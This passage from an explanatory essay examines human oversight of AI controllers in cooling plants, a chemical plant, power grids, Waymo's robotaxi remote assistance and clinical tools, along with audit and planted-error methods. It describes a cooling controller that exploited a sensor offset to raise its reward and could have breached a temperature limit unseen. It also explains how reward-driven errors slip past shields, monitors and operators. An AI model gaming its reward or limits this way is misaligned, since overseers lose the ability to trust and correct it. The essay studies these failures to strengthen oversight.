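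An operator had to flip a switch before the AI could take control. The building's usual controller took over again automatically if the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Staff on the AI team or at Trane could also disable the AI if they were uncomfortable with its choices.

In live experiments lasting three months, the AI and the usual controller ran each plant on alternate days. After adjustment for weather and demand, the AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues report that occupants were just as comfortable, but they base this on limits that building managers had set and do not describe asking the occupants.

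One energy saving came from a sensor that had drifted out of calibration. Building managers had capped the temperature of the water supply at 45°F, as measured by a main sensor. The chillers had their own sensors, which read 2°F higher. The controller learned this difference and set a chiller to 47°F, so that the main sensor would show exactly 45°F. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so this raised the controller's reward.

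Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually at 47°F, above the limit, while the display showed 45°F. The controller would have behaved the same way in either case, because it had learned how the readings were related but had no information about which was correct.

In this example, an operator who watched only the main sensor would see nothing wrong. An operator who noticed that the setting was 47°F when the limit was 45°F would have a reason to investigate, and could check the main sensor against a separate thermometer. A two-degree difference in water temperature would hardly harm anyone in a shopping centre, but the same behaviour could be dangerous where a limit protects a reactor or a pressure vessel.

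The experiment also shows why people are still useful. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted with one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which engineers discovered by comparing the AI's choices with those of the usual controller. A manager may therefore recognise a bad result that no written limit forbids, if the result is visible and the manager is looking.

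### A chemical plant in Japan

The Japanese company Yokogawa used a reinforcement learning controller to run part of a chemical plant. The controller adjusted two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It had to keep the liquid at the right level, keep the product pure and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had failed at this, so operators had worked the valves by hand.

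The developers gave the controller control of the valves in stages. It first learned on a simulator. Engineers then checked its choices against past and live data, and operators entered its proposed valve settings themselves. It controlled the valves directly only after these steps, while operators watched and the plant's existing safety systems could still shut equipment down. CISA and its partners later advised industrial plants to limit this kind of direct control.

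Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The product met the required standards, and "basically, no human intervention was required". Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant's owner formally adopted the system after almost a year of further use.

*"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's interview with plant staff, reports that several operators phoned a colleague during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa does not report that any of them stopped it. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the system, which remains in use and has cut steam consumption by 40%.

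The operators' growing confidence was reasonable, because the unfamiliar valve movements kept producing good results. But they had questioned the controller because its movements were unfamiliar. After months of seeing strange movements turn out well, an operator has little reason to phone about the next one, even if it is a mistake. Operators who rarely work the valves by hand may also lose the skill needed to judge the controller's movements, as Bainbridge warned.

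Unlike most hospitals, a chemical plant can measure much of its real goal. If the controller saved steam by making impure butadiene, product tests would probably reveal it. Slower harm, such as extra valve wear, would be easier to miss.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A runtime shield is software that checks each of a controller's actions just before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a physical limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one on simulated grids. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and calculates ρ, the load on each line as a share of its limit. If ρ is at most 1 on every line, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a permitted action that changes as few of the proposed settings as possible.

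In runs of up to 200 steps, agents trained by reinforcement learning lasted an average of 164.3 steps without the shield and 187.6 with it. The shielded average is still below 200, which suggests that such limits do not always prevent catastrophic failures, although Malik writes that they do, even in very unfamiliar conditions. An agent that chose random safe actions lasted only 102.1 steps, so a series of moves that each look safe can still end in collapse.

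A shield can also enforce too weak a limit. Suppose two lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts but currently carries 60. A shield that checks only each line's current load against its limit would approve this. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 120 megawatts and overloads. Grid operators usually guard against this by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component.

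Engineers could add that rule to a shield, but other dangers would remain. The three lines that touched trees in Ohio in 2003 were carrying less than their rated limits, but those limits were safe only if the trees had been trimmed.

Even a shield with perfect physical limits would not correct a poor target, because the controller still uses its reward to choose among the permitted actions. In the invented example of the worn switches, the shield always allows rerouting because it overloads no line. The shield limits how much damage the controller can do at once, but the small harms can continue for years.

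Malik treats a low number of blocked actions as a sign that the controller has learned to behave safely. But a controller that pursued the wrong target within the limits would also have few actions blocked, so a control room that relied on this number could mistake an error caused by the reward for good behaviour.

### Few records of what operators stopped

The published accounts of direct control give precise energy savings but say very little about human intervention.

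| System | Reported saving | What people could do | Reported interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Leave AI control at any time | No figure |
| Two commercial sites | 9% and 13% less energy | Disable the controller | No figure |
| Chemical plant | 40% less steam | Stop the controller | "Basically" none in the 35-day trial |

None of these accounts reports how many reward-driven errors occurred or how many the operators caught. The sensor in the cooling experiment comes closest to a documented example, and the researchers found it by analysing the controller's decisions. Companies wrote or co-wrote all three accounts about their own technology, so they had little reason to look for mistakes that saved energy.

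Simulated control rooms can provide more exact figures. In the 2025 study *Managing the unexpected*, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, responded to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with AI support. But the study concerns events that trigger an alarm, and a controller with the wrong target may never trigger one.

The problem extends to newer AI systems that plan and carry out series of actions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate human oversight among the recurring gaps in power systems, autonomous vehicles, computing centres and communication networks.

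A plant could start by recording every intervention, but a low count could mean either that the controller works very well or that operators are missing its errors. To tell which, the plant would need to measure what the controller's reward leaves out, such as the condition of switches and valves or the true temperature of the water.

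## Remote staff supervising driverless taxis

Plant operators usually supervise one controller at a time, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has about 70 remote staff on duty for about 3,000 cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left so many cars needing help at once that the staff fell behind and some cars stood still in traffic.

The cars stopped because Waymo had designed them to wait for a person's answer when they were unsure, and too few people were free to answer. This was not a reward-driven error. The power cut tested whether overseers are available when many systems need them at once, which a detection rate does not measure.

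### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car's software flags a situation as uncertain, it sends a question to an agent, whose advice it can use or reject. If the car waits for the reply, a human is in the loop, but only for decisions the software has flagged.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

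The February 2026 figures work out to one agent for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. If each of 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds, 25 agents working without a break could answer them all. If each car sent one every ten minutes, the company would need 150. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

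About half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad and need only a local driving licence. Markey's office also objects to their slower connection, which takes about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter in sudden danger, but it makes little difference when a car waits several minutes for an agent to become free.

### The power cut in San Francisco

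A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, that some traffic signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot.

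Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo had declined to give such figures at a conference with the regulator on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released them three weeks later.

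The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing in March (SFCTA, 2026) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of long stops, not cars. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

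A small share of failures can still do serious harm on a crowded street. San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) compiled the city's records:

| Service | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ambulance | A stationary Waymo car delayed its arrival by 40 minutes |
| Fire service | Waymo cars got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation |
| Public transport | Waymo cars blocked vehicles in seven incidents, one of them for 41 minutes |
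| Emergency dispatchers | They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times; one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold |

The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. It also warns that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the power cut.

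The backlog does not explain all of these incidents. Firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., when the backlog was growing, so its delay fits Waymo's explanation better.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for poor communication with the city. Its representatives said they had not paused the service sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The power company's estimates of when electricity would return had also been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars'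 software.

### How a queue gets out of hand

A backlog can form quickly. At a hypothetical company, 60 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 120 a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 80 a minute and reaches 1,200 after 15 minutes. A new request then waits 10 minutes while staff clear the ones ahead of it.

In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and staff can clear only a smaller number μ, a request that arrives after t minutes waits

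(λ − μ)t / μ

minutes. The table assumes that requests arrive evenly and that staff still take 30 seconds each.

| Staff | Requests per minute | Waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 110 | 0 | None |
| 60 | 130 | 150 | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 60 | 200 | 1,200 | 10 minutes |
| 90 | 200 | 300 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | None |

The team of 60 seems to have enough people until requests pass 120 a minute. Above that rate, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts. If the company ended the surge early, after five minutes, 400 requests would be waiting instead of 1,200.

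Queues also last longer than the surge that causes them. If requests fell to 60 a minute after the first 15 minutes, the staff would need another 20 minutes to clear the 1,200 requests still waiting. This may be one reason San Francisco's records show the most incidents between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Another is that the cars still had to get off the streets.

Waymo's real queue would have behaved somewhat differently. A waiting car does not reach the next dark signal, so if each car had only one open request, the queue could not have exceeded the 829 cars in the area. But stationary cars cause congestion, which can lead to more requests. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It also suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays longer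 than a staff shortage alone would. If the mobile network had failed too, the cars might not have been able to reach anyone.

### Faults shared by a whole fleet

A company can have one agent for 43 cars only if the cars usually need help at different times. In a power cut, many cars need help at once. A software fault can have the same effect, because every car with the same software may have it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after some had passed stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the cars might slow or stop for a bus but then keep going.

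A fault shared by many cars can overwhelm the remote staff with requests for help if it makes the driving software uncertain, but the staff may receive no requests at all if the software is confident and wrong. Reward-driven errors are more likely to be of this second kind. For example, if a company rewarded its cars for short journeys, the software might learn to pass cyclists too closely. It would register no uncertainty and so would not request help, and even a very large remote team would have no chance to object.

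Stopping the whole fleet is not always safe. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button that halts a system in a safe state, but a car halted at a junction can block an ambulance. Koopman raised the possibility that, in an earthquake, thousands of robotaxis could stop on roads that people needed for escape and rescue.

### A wrong answer in Austin

An available agent can still give a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

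The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there were no collisions.

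These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. But the agent was in Michigan, not overseas, and the car had already received the software update from the December recall if Waymo updated its whole fleet as planned.

In this case the overseer turned a correct decision into a wrong one, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the bus moved off. The doctors in earlier experiments sometimes did similar harm by overruling good AI advice, but they disagreed with the AI, whereas the Austin agent was answering a question that the software could not resolve.

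All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The Austin incident shows a gap in that protection. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its software has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a pedestrian. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it has sent to staff, because it sends questions about things its software could not determine with confidence.

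### Fewer requests and fewer checks

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns the company when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that it can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

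Having cars send fewer requests deals with the queue directly. In the invented example, a 40% cut, from 200 to 120 requests a minute, would help as much as hiring 40 more people. But people would also check fewer of the cars' decisions. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. A remote worker might notice an officer whom the software had missed.

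How much safety the checks provided depends on how often agents correctly told a car to wait at a dark signal, and Waymo's filing doesn't include that figure. Removing the checks would be reckless if this happened once in 100 requests, but if it happened once in a million, they did little except create queues. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how much the checks were needed, because some may have gone well thanks to an agent.

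Marking a region also replaces hundreds of small human decisions with one large one. Staff have more time to make that decision carefully, but if they get it wrong, every car in the region may repeat the mistake. A safer compromise would be to drop routine confirmation requests during a power cut but keep them for junctions where something is unusual, such as a police officer or a blocked lane.

Hiring more staff would avoid the trade-off but would leave many of them idle on ordinary days. Jain said Waymo can add agents when demand rises. At the hearing, the company could not say how many extra people it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

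### What regulators did in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. It had been drafting them since 2024, so they were not simply a response to the power cut. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also now limit the size of a company's fleet, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

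Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute call, but it does not limit how long a car waits for an answer to its own request. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to describe their remote assistance response times, which is useful information, but it does not set a minimum standard for them.

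California requires remote assistants to have training and a driving licence, which can be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the DMV dropped a proposal to require a special permit as well.

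The rules also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars did so at once. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it. More than 96% of the long stops during the power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so companies would not have to include them in these reports. The DMV could miss most of the evidence that a remote team was overloaded.

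The Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut. Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review and that the DMV was responsible for road safety (California Public Utilities Commission (2026), *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). California took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways in November, but that was because of a series of incidents in construction zones (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

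Texas is introducing licences and requiring emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A tabletop exercise could reveal a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command, but to measure how long cars would wait for help, a company would need to simulate several hundred simultaneous requests and have its usual number of staff answer them.

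## Auditing many decisions together

Reward-driven errors are usually much harder to see than a stalled taxi. Researchers found the flaws in the cost-trained risk score and the first Epic sepsis model only by comparing thousands of records. An aggregate audit makes such comparisons a regular part of oversight, instead of leaving them to outside researchers who happen to get the data.

### Three layers of oversight

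Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, they track the system's behaviour across many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The table shows these layers for their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans.

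| Layer | Who oversees | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting the scans | The scan, and the tool's flags, heatmaps and confidence scores | Continuously | Overrule the tool, look again, get a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, error patterns, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain or redesign the tool, limit its use, suspend it |
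| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims | At set intervals, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Another of their examples, an automated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, shows the difference between the first two layers. The patient watches the pump all day and can override it. High blood sugar after one dinner may only mean that the patient misjudged the carbohydrates, but if it happens after most dinners for three months, the pump's settings are probably wrong. The clinician who reviews the records each quarter is well placed to notice this pattern.

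A wrong target is harder to find. Suppose the developers of the head-scan tool used old radiology reports as labels, and radiologists had often missed small bleeds in patients with a history of brain surgery. The tool would learn to leave those bleeds unflagged. A radiologist who tends to miss them too would see no reason to correct the tool.

The safety team has a better chance of finding the missed bleeds because it can examine all the scans, but most of the signals in the table would not help. Overrides and incident reports exist only where somebody has noticed an error. The alert rate would stay steady because the tool has behaved the same way since it was installed. The team would need evidence from outside the tool's normal use, such as a list of patients who returned within a week and had a bleed on a second scan.

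Compliance officers check a tool against its approved use and formal requirements, and a tool that matches its labels may well pass. However, they also see negligence claims, which come from harmed patients and do not depend on the tool's own scores. They can order a manufacturer to retrain a tool, while a safety team may need the manufacturer's cooperation.

Systemic oversight is therefore the most likely of the three layers to reveal a wrong target, if the team has data on what happened to patients. Gaube and colleagues warn that teams at this layer can still recognise failures late, rely on poor metrics or miss important errors hidden in an average. They tried out their framework by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. This helped them find unclear responsibilities, but it does not show how many errors each layer would catch.

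### Why a hundred cases can show what one cannot

Suppose an algorithm gives one type of patient 10% less of a drug than they need. Doctors' own doses for these patients have a standard deviation of 30%, so about two-thirds fall within 30% of the average, and the algorithm's doses vary just as much. The shortfall is then only a third of a standard deviation, so a doctor who looks at one of these doses sees nothing unusual.

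An average varies much less than a single dose. If σ is the standard deviation and n the number of patients, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. For 100 patients that is 3%, so a 10% shortfall is more than three standard errors. In general, a shortfall of δ amounts to

z = δ√n / σ

standard errors. The table assumes that the auditor raises an alarm whenever the average dose is more than two standard errors below the expected one. If nothing is wrong, this rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time.

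| Patients in the audit | Standard error of the average | Shortfall in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.1 | 17% |
| 25 | 6% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.3 | 91% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.7 | Over 99.9% |

All of this assumes the auditor knows the right average dose. If the hospital takes it from doctors' past prescriptions, and doctors have been underdosing the same patients, the auditor will find no difference. Even if doctors are right on average, the hospital has to estimate their average from a sample. Comparing 100 of the algorithm's doses with 100 of the doctors' raises the standard error to 4.2%, so the shortfall is only 2.4 standard errors. The hospital would need 200 patients in each group to get back to 3.3 standard errors.

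The auditor also has to look at the right patients. If the underdosed type makes up 100 of 1,000 patients and everyone else gets the right dose, the overall average is only 1% too low. That is about one standard error, so the auditor would probably miss the problem, but would see it clearly by looking at those 100 patients separately.

Checking every possible group raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 separate groups has about a 60% chance of at least one, even if the algorithm doses everyone correctly. Requiring three standard errors instead of two cuts this to about 5%, but then an audit of 100 underdosed patients would miss the shortfall more than a third of the time. With 200 patients, the stricter threshold would catch it about 96% of the time.

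### Planted test errors

An aggregate audit checks the system, but a hospital may also want to know how well its overseers perform. One method is to plant wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many the overseers stop.

Airports have long tested their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many countries require this, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, and the defence company QinetiQ has supported the British programme for more than 20 years, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

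Besides measuring performance, planted images give screeners feedback on whether they would catch a real threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners otherwise get almost no such feedback. Planted images also mean that screeners see threats more often. This should help, because people inspect fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

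The results can also show when attention starts to fail. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of planted-image data from airport checkpoints. Under a high workload, the share of prohibited items that screeners detected fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. An airport could use such figures to decide how often screeners should take a break.

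The planted images have to look real, or screeners may learn to recognise the editing instead of the weapon. The US Federal Aviation Administration was already planning to test this in 2000 (Monichetti and Snyder, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images still look artificial.

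A mammography experiment slipped 50 cancers into a hospital's normal screening work. A hospital could use much the same method to test how well doctors oversee an AI tool, by planting a wrong AI output. The software would have to reveal the test as soon as the doctor responded, before anyone acted on the output. A planted error would still take up some of the doctor's time, which is a good reason to leave it out of urgent cases.

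Small tests give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 46%, the reviewer would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or more, and if it were 88%, about a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or fewer. A score of 14 out of 20 therefore cannot distinguish a reviewer who misses half of all errors from one who misses one in eight.

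If the reviewer caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63–76%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining a lot of data before judging an individual, and using a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find. A hospital could get 200 results sooner by giving 20 tests to each of ten reviewers. That would measure the team's detection rate fairly well but would not reliably show which reviewers needed more training.

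A representative library of reward-driven errors is difficult to build. An airport knows what guns look like, but a hospital that does not know its system has the wrong target cannot plant the errors that target causes. If the invented emergency department planted mistyped arrival times, it would not be testing whether its nurses notice a patient with abdominal pain who has waited past the four-hour limit. It could still conclude that oversight works because the nurses caught nearly all of the mistyped times. A department that knew enough to plant the missed patient as a test could change the reward instead.

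Planted errors are more useful when an overseer can recognise a bad decision but has a reason to let it through. In the WISeR pilot, for example, Medicare could send the companies invented requests that clearly meet its coverage rules and count how many they deny. The requests would not be marked as tests for either the software or the reviewers.

### How much hospitals monitor AI after launch

Many hospitals seem to do little systematic monitoring once an AI tool is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

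The review cannot establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Researchers describing how they built a tool may not report what happened afterwards, and a hospital can monitor a tool without publishing anything about it. Duke University (2026) says its health system has a programme that builds evaluation and continuing monitoring of AI into its operations.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) finds that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have funding to audit how a tool treats different groups.

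Part of the reason may be that nobody clearly has the job. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly allocated, and discusses the cost-trained risk score and the Epic sepsis model as examples. An audit of the target requires knowing both what the model was trained to predict and what happened to the patients, but often the manufacturer knows the first and the hospital knows the second.

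Much of the proposed monitoring, though sensible, would also miss a target that was wrong from the start. Yesil and the clinicians' guide both warn about drift, in which a model gets worse because patients, equipment or hospital routines change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, models built on earlier patients performed unpredictably. Stanford HAI proposes software that alerts clinicians when a brain-bleed detector's predictions are uncertain.

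### What audits need and what they miss

An auditor needs a measure of the real goal to tell whether a model has the wrong target. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) distinguishes a model's statistical performance from its outcome performance, meaning whether patients benefit from it. To measure outcomes, staff must link each prediction to what later happened to the patient. IHI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources but considers it the best way to find out whether a tool is worth having.

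Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The other devices may work well, but a hospital that buys one usually has no earlier outcome study to compare its own results with.

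Outcome audits also need many more patients than dose audits. Suppose the 10% dose shortfall in the invented example raises the death rate from 10% to 12%. An auditor would need about 2,500 patients to detect that rise as reliably as they could detect the dose shortfall with 100. A hospital that treats two such patients a week would reach 100 in just under a year, but would take about 24 years to reach 2,500. Ten similar hospitals that shared their records would still need more than two years.

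Counting deaths is useful because everyone agrees on the need to prevent them. The quicker audit requires an agreed dose to compare with the algorithm's, and doctors often disagree about the right dose, as they did in the simulated sepsis ward. An auditor who counts deaths still has to rule out other causes, because the underdosed patients may have been sicker to begin with. The auditor can do this by randomly assigning patients to the algorithm or to ordinary care, or by alternating between the two, as the engineers did with the cooling plants.

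A hospital facing a 24-year wait will be tempted to audit something that changes faster, such as blood pressure or length of stay, but that measure may also be a bad proxy. The care programme algorithm would have done very well in an audit of how accurately it predicted spending, even though spending was a poor proxy for patients' health needs.

This objection is serious, but an audit can work with an imperfect measure if the measure's flaws differ enough from those of the training target. The researchers who exposed the cost-trained score counted patients' recorded chronic conditions. That count is imperfect because people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness, which would make the algorithm's bias look smaller than it was. The count still revealed a large gap. Using several measures makes it less likely that all of them miss the same error. Keeping some of them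 out of the manufacturer's contract also helps, so that nobody trains the system to do well on the audit.

Another objection is that audits find harm only after it has happened. In the dosing example, 100 patients receive too little of the drug before the hospital has good evidence of a problem. In a power grid, an audit might reveal worn switches, but it would come far too late to stop a blackout. Audits therefore can't replace the radiologist or the grid operator, who can sometimes prevent sudden and obvious harm.

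Hospitals can reduce this harm by running a new system silently before anyone acts on its output, as Mass General Brigham did with the revised sepsis model. A silent run can show that an algorithm would have given one type of patient a lower dose than doctors did, without exposing anyone to that dose, but it cannot show whether the lower dose would have been worse for them. The harm from finding an error late also has to be compared with the harm from never finding it, because an error that looks normal in each case can continue for as long as the system is in use.

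Overseers who review single cases can also improve audits by suggesting what to look for. A nurse in the emergency department may notice that patients with abdominal pain keep waiting past four hours. A few such patients could be a coincidence, and the nurse can't see the whole year's figures. But an auditor who receives the report can compare waiting times by type of complaint in the department's records. Because the nurse named the group in advance, the auditor tests one comparison instead of 40 and can take a difference of two standard errors much more seriously.
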